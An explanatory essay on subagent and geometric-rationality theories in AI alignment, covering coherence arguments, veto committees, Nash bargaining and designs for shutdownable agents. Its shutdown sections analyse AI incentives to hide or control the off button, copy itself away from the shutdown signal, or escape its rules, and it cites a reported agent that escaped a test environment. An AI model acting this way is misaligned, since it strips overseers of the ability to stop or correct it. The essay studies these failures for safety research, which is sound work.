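# What subagent and geometric rationality theories imply for AI alignment

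## The theories and the four uses proposed for them

Subagent theories describe an agent as several parts, each with its own goals, that act together only by agreement. Geometric rationality is a family of decision methods that look for the option with the largest product, or geometric mean, of the quantities at stake, whereas standard decision theory adds them. Bargaining connects the two ideas, because a bargain needs every party's consent and the best-known formula for a fair bargain is a product. Both ideas have entered AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, mainly as alternatives to a model of the ideal agent that the field took from economics.

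### The single maximizer

In that picture an agent has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number such that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Actions rarely have certain outcomes, so the agent needs probabilities as well. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts from money. A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. Put utilities in place of pounds, and the agent's own degrees of belief in place of the coin's odds, and the same sum gives the expected utility of an action *a*:

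$$EU(a)=\sum_{s} Cr(s)\,U(s_a)$$

Here *s* ranges over the ways the world might be, *Cr(s)* is the agent's degree of belief in *s*, and *U(s<sub>a</sub>)* is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that world. An expected utility maximizer picks the action with the largest sum. Bales points out that, for predicting an AI, it is enough that the AI chooses as if it calculated these sums.

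John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be described as an expected utility maximizer exactly when its preferences among gambles obey four rules. Completeness means that the agent ranks every pair of options, ties allowed. Transitivity means that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. Continuity applies when the agent prefers A to B and B to C. Offered a choice between B and a gamble between A and C, it prefers the gamble if the chance of A is high enough and B if that chance is low enough. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

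Much of the theory of AI risk assumes that very capable AIs will fit this description. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, and the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea. It is usually supported by a coherence argument, which is meant to show that any other kind of agent will choose options that are worse by its own standards. The simplest example is an agent with cyclic preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will pay a little for each swap and end up where it began, but with less money. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), studies such traps, in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

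The philosopher Elliott Thornley laid out the full argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) in order to attack its first premise, which is that theorems show that an agent which is not an expected utility maximizer is liable to choose a strategy when a plainly better one was available. The next step is that advanced AIs will not make such mistakes, so they will be expected utility maximizers. Writers then usually add instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give reasons for the same means. A maximizer of almost anything does better with more resources, and does worse if somebody turns it off or rewrites its goals.

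Thornley's criticism focuses on completeness, the assumption that an agent comparing any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a person must choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If the person were indifferent, adding one dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. But often it would not, because a dollar is too little to decide the choice. The person then has incomplete preferences, meaning that some pairs of options stay unranked. A single utility function cannot represent such preferences, but a group of subagents can.

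### Committees with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2019) illustrates that point with an agent choosing pizza toppings. The agent prefers any topping to plain cheese and likes pepperoni and mushroom together best, but between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone it keeps whichever it already has. A committee of two can take the agent's place. One member cares only about getting pepperoni and the other only about getting mushrooms, and the committee changes its pizza only if neither member objects.

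Suppose the committee starts with plain cheese and is offered pepperoni. It accepts, because the pepperoni member gains and the mushroom member loses nothing. If it is then offered mushroom in exchange for the pepperoni, the pepperoni member vetoes the swap. Had mushroom been offered first, the committee would have kept that and turned down the pepperoni. It would accept a pizza with both toppings whichever of these pizzas it had. The final pizza can therefore depend on the order of the offers, but the committee never trades its way down to a pizza it ranks lower. Unlike an indifferent agent, which would swap pepperoni for mushroom and back again as long as the swaps were free, the committee refuses to swap in either direction.

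This is a veto committee, a composite agent that leaves the current or default option only if no member objects. A composite agent is one whose choices result from voting, vetoes, trade or bargaining among subagents. For any finite set of options and any preferences among them that contain no cycles, some veto committee of utility maximizers reproduces those preferences exactly. If the committee must favour one option over another exactly when no member ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher, the smallest number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences. An agent that ranks every pair of options has order dimension one, which is the ordinary case of a single utility function. The pizza agent has order dimension two.

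A puzzle about financial markets motivated Wentworth. Economists treat markets as the standard example of a system that nobody can reliably exploit, yet a market in general has no utility function. Its trades depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which in turn depends on earlier trades. Because the traders will not spontaneously give their wealth to one another, the market has no preference between distributions and stays with the one it has, as a veto committee would.

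The result covers only choices among definite outcomes, and Wentworth left the extension to uncertain ones as an open conjecture. It also describes only outward behaviour, so a system that acts like a committee need not contain anything that resembles members. Wentworth has since changed his mind about how stable such committees are. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the members would do better to sign a contract that ranks the options they had left unranked.

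Other researchers want a theory in which the whole and its parts are the same kind of thing. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, calls his version coalitional agency. In it, agents at every scale, from a person's inner drives to companies and countries, are coalitions of cooperating and competing subagents. Jan Kulveit, of the research group ACS, argues in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) that alignment research lacks the mathematics to describe agents made of agents. Kulveit wants a formalism that treats both a company and its employees as agents, and that can describe a conflict between them or the company gaining agency at the employees' expense. Kulveit argues that voting theory is not enough because it combines agents into something that is not an agent.

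### Bargains and geometric means

Vetoes rule out some changes but do not determine which of the remaining ones to make. For example, a committee holding plain cheese would accept either single topping, so the veto rule does not settle the choice if both are on offer. Bargaining theory provides a way to choose. In the standard set-up, which *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) states for any number of players, the parties can reach certain combinations of utilities if they all agree. Otherwise, each gets its disagreement point. Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, chooses the option that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement points. A weighted version raises each gain to a power that can differ between parties, so that some count for more.

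*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which two parties divide a pie and neither gets any if they fail to agree. One party's utility equals its share, *x*. The other party is risk-averse, and its utility is the square root of its share, √(1 − *x*). Nash bargaining maximizes the product of their utilities, *x*√(1 − *x*), which peaks at *x* = 2/3. The utilities are then about 0.667 and 0.577, and their product is 0.385, compared with 0.354 for an even split. The risk-averse party gets the smaller share because each additional slice adds less to its utility than the one before.

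Adding utilities would be simpler than multiplying them, but the result would depend on the units, and utility has no natural unit. Doubling every number in a person's utility function leaves their preferences unchanged, but it can change which split has the largest sum. In the pie case, maximizing the sum gives the risk-neutral party three quarters of the pie, and doubling the other party's numbers reduces that share to zero. The Nash split still gives the risk-neutral party two thirds, because doubling one party's numbers doubles every product, so the same split still has the largest one.

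The outcome of Nash bargaining depends on the disagreement point, which is the utility each party gets without a deal. If the risk-neutral party could count on a utility of 0.4 without a deal, its share would rise from two thirds to four fifths. Whoever sets the disagreement point therefore decides much of the outcome, yet *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* observes that designers of systems with several learning agents usually leave it implicit.

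The geometric expectation puts this product into a wider family. For a quantity *X* that takes the non-negative values *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub> with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>n</sub>, it is the probability-weighted geometric mean:

$$\mathbb{G}[X]=x_1^{p_1}x_2^{p_2}\cdots x_n^{p_n}=e^{\mathbb{E}[\ln X]}$$

The right-hand side, the exponential of the expected logarithm, applies when all the values are positive. For example, a gamble that yields 1 or 9 at even odds has an ordinary expectation of 5 and a geometric expectation of √(1 × 9) = 3. Given a choice between this gamble and a sure 4, an agent that maximizes the ordinary expectation takes the gamble, while an agent that maximizes the geometric expectation takes the 4. If the 1 were a 0, the geometric expectation would be zero, however large the other prize.

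If you choose for a group without knowing which of its *n* members you are, and you are equally likely to be each, the geometric expectation of your gain over the disagreement point is the *n*th root of the product of everyone's gains. Whatever maximizes a positive product also maximizes its root, so the choice that maximizes this expectation is the Nash bargain. If you are more likely to be some members than others, the maximizing choice is the weighted Nash bargain. In the pie example, the expectation peaks at the same two-thirds split, where it is the square root of 0.385, or about 0.62.

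The mathematician Scott Garrabrant drew this connection. His *Geometric Rationality* (2022) uses the title phrase for a cluster of techniques that tend to maximize the geometric expectation of natural features of the world or the self. These techniques include Nash bargaining and Kelly betting, which sizes bets to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth.

A Kelly bettor is still an expected utility maximizer, with utility equal to the logarithm of its money, but a group that bargains by Nash's rule may not be. Suppose two people want the same indivisible prize, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and neither gets anything if they disagree. Giving the prize to either person makes the product of their utilities 1 × 0 = 0, so the group is indifferent between the two assignments. A coin toss gives each person an expected utility of one half, for a product of one quarter, so the group strictly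 prefers it. This violates the independence axiom, under which a mixture of two equally good options, such as the coin toss, can be no better than either. Garrabrant accepts the group's preference for the coin toss and rejects the axiom.

### What the theories are for

The most concrete proposal is to build an AI as a committee of subagents, each with a veto. Its first target is the shutdown problem, which is how to design a useful agent that neither resists nor seeks being switched off. In the simplest design, one subagent pursues the task, another pursues shutdown, and the AI takes a default action whenever either objects. The task subagent then cannot build a successor machine that ignores the off switch, because the shutdown subagent would veto it. Making an AI want exactly what people want has proved difficult, so Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proposes training agents to have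 incomplete preferences, to keep them shutdownable even if that effort fails. Either approach would succeed if the resulting AI responded to the off switch, otherwise left it alone, did enough work to be worth running, and kept doing all three as it learned and changed.

A second use is to combine different people's preferences, or different values, by bargaining. The parties might be the users of one system, populations with different moral views, or the conflicting wishes of a single person. Kulveit points out that it is hard to align an AI with a human who is not aligned with himself. A good method would leave every party at least as well off as without an agreement, and would not let anyone control the result by having very intense preferences or by lying about them. Somebody would also have to defend the choice of disagreement point, the outcome if the parties fail to agree, to the people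 who lose by it.

Some researchers also hope to use geometric objectives to make optimization less extreme. An agent that maximizes an ordinary average will accept near-certain ruin for a small enough chance of a large enough prize. A geometric mean penalizes outcomes close to zero so heavily that such bets become unattractive. This would count as a safety measure only if the system turned down the gambles people fear, remained competent at ordinary work, and applied the mean to a quantity whose collapse people care about. A system that guards only its own wealth against ruin could still be unsafe.

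The remaining use is theoretical. If composite agents can be as competent as single maximizers, the argument that capable AIs must become dangerous utility maximizers needs to be re-examined. *Coalitional agency* (Ngo, 2024) suggests that an AI made of many goals might resist collapsing into pursuing one simple goal if the other goals have enough bargaining power, though Ngo describes the idea as speculative and vague. This use requires showing both that capable AIs can remain coalitions without becoming less competent and that coalitions are less dangerous. The second does not follow from the first, because a coalition can also seek resources.

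Most of the evidence on all four uses is proof and argument. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) is typical of the formal work. It models agents as probability distributions and merges them by logarithmic pooling, which is essentially a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities. It then derives an exact condition under which an agent gains from joining a group, and proves a theorem on the existence of groups in which every member gains. Such results show what is possible under their assumptions, but whether a trained neural network meets those assumptions is an empirical question. The empirical work is newer and more limited. It consists of experiments that train agents to lack certain preferences or that combine several reward signals, measurements of how far current models act as single maximizers, and studies of AI systems set to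 check one another. The remaining evidence is the judgment of researchers who have worked with these ideas and disagree about their promise.

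## Whether competence requires a single utility function

The coherence-based argument for expecting dangerous AI has four steps:

1. Highly capable agents avoid exploitable behaviour, meaning choices that predictably leave them worse off by their own standards.
2. Agents that avoid exploitable behaviour maximize expected utility.
3. Agents that maximize expected utility pursue some goal without limit.
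4. Agents that pursue a goal without limit are dangerous, because of instrumental convergence.

Subagent theories and geometric rationality both challenge the claim that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation. A veto committee violates the completeness axiom, and a group that bargains by Nash's rule violates independence, so neither maximizes expected utility. If such agents can still avoid exploitation, competence does not require a single utility function.

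### Avoiding exploitation

The textbook example of an exploitable agent is one with cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent has an apple, and would pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a banana for a carrot, or a carrot for an apple. If a trader offers those swaps in turn, the agent ends up with the apple again but has lost three pence. Repeating this cycle, known as a money pump, a hundred times costs the agent £3, even though it agrees to every trade.

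Bales doubts that even very capable AIs will lose every such weakness. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If one director ranks three plans Z, X, Y, another ranks them X, Y, Z, and a third ranks them Y, Z, X, a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards survive this, perhaps because nobody is in a position to exploit the cycles. Bales adds that people who take advantage of others mostly use lies, threats or better information, which work just as well against a perfect maximizer. Exact expected-utility calculations over a detailed picture of the world are also computationally intractable, and developers could put the effort of removing every inconsistency into improving the system in other ways.

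These points weaken but do not overturn the claim that capable agents avoid exploitation. Adversaries have far more chances to find a money pump in an AI that millions of people can query than in a company board. Bales also allows that the pressure to be competent may push AIs towards behaving like expected utility maximizers, particularly in situations they meet often or where somebody is likely to exploit them. A cycle as crude as the one with the fruit would probably not last long. Veto committees, however, have gaps in their rankings rather than cycles.

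### Gaps in the ranking

The same money pump fails against the pizza committee, because one member or the other vetoes any swap between pepperoni and mushroom. No other sequence of offers would work either. Every trade the committee accepts makes at least one member better off and none worse off, so a series of trades could leave the committee with its original pizza but a few pennies poorer only if some member preferred having the same pizza and less money. *Why Subagents?* therefore argues that there is nothing inherently wrong with an agent that refuses to trade between two options in either direction.

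An agent with similar gaps in its preferences is easier to exploit if it doesn't tend to keep what it has. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such an agent in 1997. The agent cannot rank the wedding album against the Fabergé egg, whether or not a dollar is added to the egg, like the person in Thornley's example. It can take the egg and the dollar now, or move on to a choice between the album and the egg alone. Its preferences allow it to move on and then take the egg, losing the dollar. An agent that tossed a coin for each choice would do this one time in four.

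Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that nothing forces the agent into this loss. The agent can adopt a rule of never choosing an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. After passing up the egg and the dollar, it would then take the album. The rule blocks every money pump that relies on gaps. Thornley also proves that the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. To require this, the rule would have to exclude one remaining option for being worse than the one turned down, and leave only an option that is worse still. Both would then be worse than what the agent gave up, and an agent that looked ahead would not have given it up.

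Thornley also checked the theorems that writers on AI risk cite and found that none shows that every agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if it is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none.

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | An agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as an expected utility maximizer | Whether breaking an axiom costs the agent anything |
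| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | What the agent's preferences must be like |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | What the agent's preferences must be like |
| Complete class theorem | A policy escapes domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | Whether preferences are complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

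Gustafsson's book gives money-pump arguments for the individual axioms. But its arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences either.

In the comments on Thornley's essay, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected with a small theorem about agents that put a price on every switch between possible worlds. If no series of switches can pump such an agent, and it would pay to move from world A to world B and from B to C, then it would demand payment to move from C back to A. Thornley replied that ruling out cycles is much weaker than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah also thought that writers who leave out the completeness assumption are merely summarizing mathematics in English, and that others had already made Thornley's criticism. Both agreed that an agent with complete and transitive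 preferences that fails to maximize expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, but they disagreed about how much it matters to leave out completeness. It matters a great deal for veto committees, because their preferences are incomplete.

A harder objection is that an agent without a single utility function may look more and more like a single maximizer as its choices accumulate, and people who want to predict an AI care about what it does. For example, an agent that passes up the egg and the dollar, then takes the album over the bare egg, has acted as if it ranked the album highest. But the apparent ranking comes only from choices that were arbitrary when the agent made them. An agent with the same preferences could have kept the egg and the dollar, and nobody could have predicted which ranking would appear.

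Thornley's argument therefore shows that agents with gaps can be competent, but not that training will produce any. Critics have asked for an example of a powerful and useful system with such gaps. Gaps might also close through the contracts that *Why Not Subagents?* predicts, though the researcher Sami Petersen disputes that argument.

### A couple who keep to their plan

Garrabrant's agents can rank every pair of options, but they break independence. His main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is the stronger. Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like far more than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They put the chance of a job offer at 80 percent. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit the story if zero stands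 for what each gets without agreement:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Product | 3 | 8 | 40 |

The couple judges a plan by multiplying Alice's expected utility by Bob's. If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, they choose Boston, which has a product of 8 to Atlanta's 3. When the California job is also possible, they plan to go there if the offer comes and need a fallback in case it does not. If the fallback is Boston, Alice expects 2 and Bob expects 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 4 = 16.8, for a product of 33.6. If it is Atlanta, Alice expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 and Bob expects 16.2, for a product of 35.64, so they choose Atlanta. Because most of Bob's expected utility comes from California, switching the fallback from Boston to Atlanta lowers it by less than 4 percent, while raising Alice's by 10 percent.

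This pattern violates independence. Both plans contain the same 80 percent chance of California, so a couple that prefers Boston to Atlanta should also prefer Boston as the fallback. A couple that added its utilities would do so, because Boston totals 6 to Atlanta's 4 when the cities stand alone, and the plan with Boston as the fallback totals 18.8 to 18.4 for the plan with Atlanta.

The pattern seems to expose them to a Dutch book, a set of trades that guarantees a loss. Suppose the job offer never comes, and a trader offers to move them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. If they compare the two cities afresh, Boston wins by 8 to 3 and they pay. They have then paid for a plan, California if the offer comes and Boston if it doesn't, that they could have had for free.

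Garrabrant answers that the couple would turn the trader down. Their plan gave Bob a large chance of something he badly wanted, and in return he accepted Atlanta if that chance failed. When it does fail, the couple still gives weight to the possible worlds in which Bob got the job. Garrabrant calls this being updateless, because the couple does not fully revise its choice after the bad news. He extends the idea to a couple that never discussed a fallback but asks what it would have agreed to.

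The couple escapes much as Thornley's agent does. Both let their choice depend on possibilities that are no longer open, whereas the pumps work on an agent that considers only what lies ahead. But this defence is widely available. Even the agent with the fruit could protect itself by refusing any trade that would complete a circle. If a suitable policy can protect almost any preferences, an agent's avoidance of exploitation is little evidence of what its preferences are. That undermines the inference to a single utility function, but it also makes resistance to pumps a poor argument for geometric preferences.

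Critics of the example hold that the couple has a rule for making joint decisions, not preferences of its own. On this view, Bob still wants to live in Boston after the job falls through, and he moves to Atlanta only because he promised Alice. A group may adopt such a joint rule to be fair or to discourage lying, even if the rule would look irrational in one person. The economist John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s that a group must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group and all its members satisfy the expected utility axioms and the group follows its members whenever they all agree. Bob and Alice might also both do better with a contract under which Bob gets Boston and compensates Alice, although Garrabrant assumes that adequate compensation is impossible.

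Garrabrant responds by asking why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple does not. He thinks one person can sensibly treat different kinds of desire as the couple treats its members. This analogy leaves open what kind of AI such bargaining would produce. Suppose two AIs with conflicting goals agree to share power by a fair coin toss. They could toss the coin first and then build an ordinary maximizer for whichever goal wins. Their joint decision would violate independence, but the resulting machine would have a single utility function.

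### How little maximization predicts

Even if capable AIs do maximize expected utility, they need not pursue a goal without limit. Shah objects that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that an agent could always have a utility function that rates its actual history above every other. One such function assigns 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A robot that twitches at random maximizes a function of this kind, but it has no use for extra resources and no reason to resist shutdown.

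The agent that traded fruit can be defended in the same way. Bales points out that its utilities could depend on time, so that it values a banana above an apple at the first trade, a carrot above a banana at the second, and an apple above a carrot at the third. In that case, it got what it wanted each time, and the three pence were a fair price. Whether a trader has exploited an agent therefore depends on what the agent's preferences are about, which the axioms don't specify.

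This point also qualifies the case for composite agents. The pizza committee has no utility function over toppings, but an observer can invent one over its complete history of trades. A critic can also treat "Atlanta after losing the job" and "Atlanta with no job ever in prospect" as different outcomes, and so give Alice and Bob an ordinary utility function. Saying that an agent lacks a utility function is therefore informative only once someone has specified the outcomes.

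Defenders of coherence arguments can respond by restricting what counts as an outcome. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth (2024) considers a world in which each action has one definite result and the agent values only the state of the world at a final time. Consistency then rules out some behaviour. If an agent steers towards X when it could have reached Y, and from another starting point steers towards Y when it could have reached X, no strict ranking of final states explains both choices. This result depends on the restriction, so someone still has to argue that a real AI would care only about final states.

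*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and the pursuit of goals. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Goal-directed here means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A force towards such behaviour is plausible in an agent that already cares about outcomes. If it notices that one of its habits keeps undoing the work of another, it has a reason to change one of them. The twitching robot has no such reason, because it has no goals to frustrate. Coherence may therefore make existing goals more consistent, but it cannot explain where an AI's goals come from.

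### The argument without the theorem

Shah holds that one can't argue for AI risk from coherence theorems alone. One must also argue that AIs will be goal-directed, and Shah finds some of the arguments for that plausible. The most direct is that developers want systems that get results, so they reward results in training. Yudkowsky answers the triviality objection on these grounds. He argues that if training grades later outcomes, it will penalize strategies that go round in circles, so it is unlikely to produce a system that favors circular trades.

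In the restated argument, developers train AIs to achieve outcomes over longer and longer tasks, and some of those AIs come to care about outcomes strongly enough to override other considerations, such as staying within their instructions. Those outcomes differ from what people want, and the AIs are capable enough for the difference to matter. They seek resources and continued operation because both would help them achieve those outcomes.

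Each of these empirical claims could be false. An AI might care about both results and how it obtains them, in which case it would not pursue any outcome without limit. But *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent powered by OpenAI models pursued a cybersecurity benchmark so aggressively that it escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets.

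The restated argument doesn't depend on complete preferences or independence. It applies to a committee as much as to a single maximizer, if training has made the members care about outcomes and none of them objects to acquiring more resources. The failure of the theorem matters more for design than for this argument. Researchers who believed that competent agents must have complete preferences had reason to dismiss any safety proposal that relied on gaps in preferences. Thornley's critique removes that reason, but designers still have to show that an agent with gaps can be both useful and safe.

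## Designs in which every part of an AI can veto its actions

Even if agents can be competent without a single utility function, someone still has to design an agent that people can switch off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley proves that agents meeting some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when doing so sets back their other goals. A maximizer that expects to achieve more by running than by stopping has a reason to keep people from pressing the button, but if its designers make stopping more rewarding, it has a reason to press the button itself.

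In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) try to remove both motives with a veto committee. They don't claim a full solution, but present it as a way past the obstacles that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, met in its earlier work on the problem.

### Two subagents and a button

The model has two time steps. The AI acts, somebody either presses the button or doesn't, and the AI observes whether it was pressed and acts again. A single action can be large, such as building another AI. The AI contains two expected utility maximizers. The task subagent has a utility function *u*<sub>1</sub> that rewards the AI's normal work, and the shutdown subagent has a utility function *u*<sub>2</sub> that rewards shutting down. The AI takes a default action unless both subagents agree on another.

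The subagents also reason in an unusual way about the button:

$$\text{task subagent: maximize } \mathbb{E}[u_1 \mid do(\text{button unpressed}),\ \text{observations}]$$

$$\text{shutdown subagent: maximize } \mathbb{E}[u_2 \mid do(\text{button pressed}),\ \text{observations}]$$

The *do* operation, which comes from the mathematics of causation, fixes the button's state from outside and cuts every link from earlier events to it. The AI's beliefs about its operators stay the same, and nothing it does can affect the button. The task subagent therefore plans as though the button will stay up whatever happens, and the shutdown subagent plans as though it will go down whatever happens. Ordinary conditioning instead treats the button's state as something the AI has learned, which also changes its beliefs about the causes. For example, an AI that learns that the button is down should infer that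 its operators were probably worried.

The two subagents are certain of opposite things about the button, so they can make a bargain in which neither expects to give anything up. The task subagent promises to obey the shutdown subagent if the button is pressed, which it treats as impossible. In return, the shutdown subagent promises to obey the task subagent if the button isn't pressed. Once the button's state is known, the subagent that was right controls the AI, so the AI responds to the button.

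The vetoes protect this bargain during the first step by requiring any action to be at least as good as the default for both subagents. The AI therefore cannot build a successor that ignores the button.

The *do* operation is meant to remove the motive to manipulate the button. Nothing in either subagent's model influences the button, so neither sees any gain in guarding or pressing it. Wentworth and Lorell are less confident of this than of their other claims, because the AI might acquire a motive through bets with outsiders who model the button normally. The vetoes do not help prevent manipulation. In the discussion below the proposal, Wentworth agreed that the shutdown subagent would not object to the button's removal, and that it is useful for blocking successors that only pursue the task. Gaps in the AI's preferences are not enough to prevent manipulation either. *What's Hard About The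 Shutdown Problem* describes an agent that refuses any net shift of probability between two groups of outcomes, but still manipulates the button to rearrange the probabilities within one group.

A commenter's example shows what the *do* operation changes. It has three equally likely scenarios. In the first, the operators press the button, and in the second, they don't. Both subagents get 0 in either case. In the third, the AI gains control of the button, which is worth 6 to the task subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent. The committee has to decide in advance whether it would press the button in the third scenario.

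| Plan if the AI controls the button | Task subagent, ordinary conditioning | Shutdown subagent, ordinary conditioning | Task subagent, *do* | Shutdown subagent, *do* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press it | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Leave it up | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

With ordinary conditioning, the task subagent averages only over scenarios in which the button stays up, and the shutdown subagent only over those in which it goes down. Leaving the button up adds the scenario to the task subagent's average, which it raises, and removes it from the shutdown subagent's average, which it was lowering. Both subagents therefore favour keeping the button up. Under the *do* operation, all three scenarios stay in both averages whatever the plan, so neither subagent gains from either choice.

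### Objections to the design

The commenter accepted that the *do* operation blocks this conspiracy, but pointed out that it leaves the AI with no reason to let people reach the button. Both subagents have bet everything on the button's state and want to read it reliably, so they might lock it in a vault full of sensors, with no humans inside. Another worry in the thread was that the AI would copy itself to other computers and leave behind the equipment that transmits the signal. Wentworth replied that copying is harmless as long as the copies obey the signal, and that both subagents want an accurate reading because each expects it to be favourable. This gives the AI a reason to find out whether somebody has pressed the button, but no reason to make sure that people still can. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their AI would not try to preserve the button's function, and would not particularly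 care if its work happened to kill the operators.

Thornley objected that each subagent must be badly mistaken about the chance of shutdown. Such a mistake may be hard to maintain in a capable system and may distort its other beliefs. Wentworth agreed that this is a drawback. An AI that treats the button as independent of the person pressing it could also lose money by betting against anyone who knows better. Wentworth first suggested adding a subagent that has accurate beliefs and cares only about profiting from the AI's internal bets. He did not know whether this would bring back the motive to influence the button. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) instead proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length.

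Thornley's other objection was that vetoes could block investment. Suppose the default yields 0 in every period, while investing yields −1 in the first period and 10 in every later period until shutdown. Over ten periods, investing yields −1 + 9 × 10 = 89. Even with a 1 percent chance of shutdown after the first period, the expected total is about 88, so the AI's users would want it to invest. But the shutdown subagent is certain that shutdown follows the first period. If it counts losses as the task subagent does, it compares −1 with 0 and vetoes the investment.

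Wentworth replied that the shutdown subagent need not count expenses that way. The subagents have different utility functions, so an investment that lowers the task subagent's utility by 1 might not lower the shutdown subagent's at all. That would answer the example, but much would then depend on how the shutdown subagent's utility function is designed. The function must rank a successor that ignores the button below the default, without penalizing ordinary expenses. It must also rank some useful action above the default. If the default is to do nothing, a subagent that wants shutdown may veto everything.

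Wentworth and Lorell also leave open how to divide bargaining power. Many actions may be better than the default for both subagents, so somebody has to decide whose wishes count for more in the choice. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of the power to the task subagent. A commenter doubted that designers could do this while both subagents hold real vetoes, because either could threaten to veto everything unless it got an equal share. The commenter suggested giving the subagents unequal computing power, making some vetoes work only some of the time, or giving the subagents beliefs that make threats seem not worth making, but saw problems with all three. The last option would add more false beliefs to a design that already depends on two.

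The model also assumes that the subagents can sign binding contracts and will follow the rules. Contracts could let subagents trade away their vetoes, and a subagent much more capable than its partner might disable the partner before the button's state is settled. Wentworth and Lorell list this kind of escape from the rules as an unsolved problem.

### Bargaining without the causal step

A simpler design drops the false beliefs and relies on bargaining alone. The researcher A.H. tried this in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem*. The task subagent and the shutdown subagent each have a utility function that runs from 0 to 1, and the AI maximizes the expected value of their product. The shutdown subagent gets 1 if the AI obeys a pressed button, 0 if it disobeys, and a constant if nobody presses the button. Disobedience makes the product zero, so the AI always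 obeys as long as the task subagent gives shutdown a utility above zero.

But the AI still has a reason to influence whether anybody presses the button. Suppose the task subagent gets 0.9 if the AI keeps working and 0.2 if it shuts down, and the constant is 0.5. The product is 0.45 if nobody presses the button and 0.2 if somebody does, so at even odds the expected product is 0.325. Suppose the AI can also hide the button, which reduces the chance of a press to 10 percent but takes some effort, so that continued work is worth only 0.85. The expected product is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.5, or about 0.40, so the AI hides the button.

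Changing the constant doesn't solve the problem. If it is 0.1, the product without a press drops to 0.09, and the AI would do better if somebody pressed the button. The two cases are equal only when the constant is 2/9, and that value changes whenever the task gets easier or harder. The MIRI researcher Nate Soares and colleagues had found the same three possibilities in their original paper on the problem: the AI has an incentive to get the button pressed, has an incentive to prevent the press, or is indifferent because somebody has balanced the utilities exactly.

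A.H.'s agent averages the products, whereas Nash bargaining over gambles multiplies the parties' average utilities, as Alice and Bob did. The agent fails with either method. In the example with a constant of 0.5, multiplying the averages gives 0.43 for hiding the button and 0.41 for leaving it alone. A.H. does not claim that the result refutes Wentworth and Lorell, whose subagents reason differently about the button. But the result does suggest that their design needs the false beliefs Thornley dislikes.

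### The arithmetic of many vetoes

Two subagents are enough only when there is just one moment when somebody could press the button. When there are more, Wentworth and Lorell use one subagent for each moment when somebody could first press it, and one for the case where nobody ever does. A machine with a hundred such moments would have 101 subagents, each with a veto.

One commenter thought this might work for shutdown but not for finer control. People might ask an AI to design a fusion power plant, bake a chocolate cake or run a pottery company. If every possible instruction had its own subagent, the number of vetoes would grow exponentially, and even a small chance that any one member objects would make an objection from somebody nearly certain. If each of *n* members independently vetoes a fraction *p* of proposals, the committee approves a fraction

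$$(1-p)^n$$

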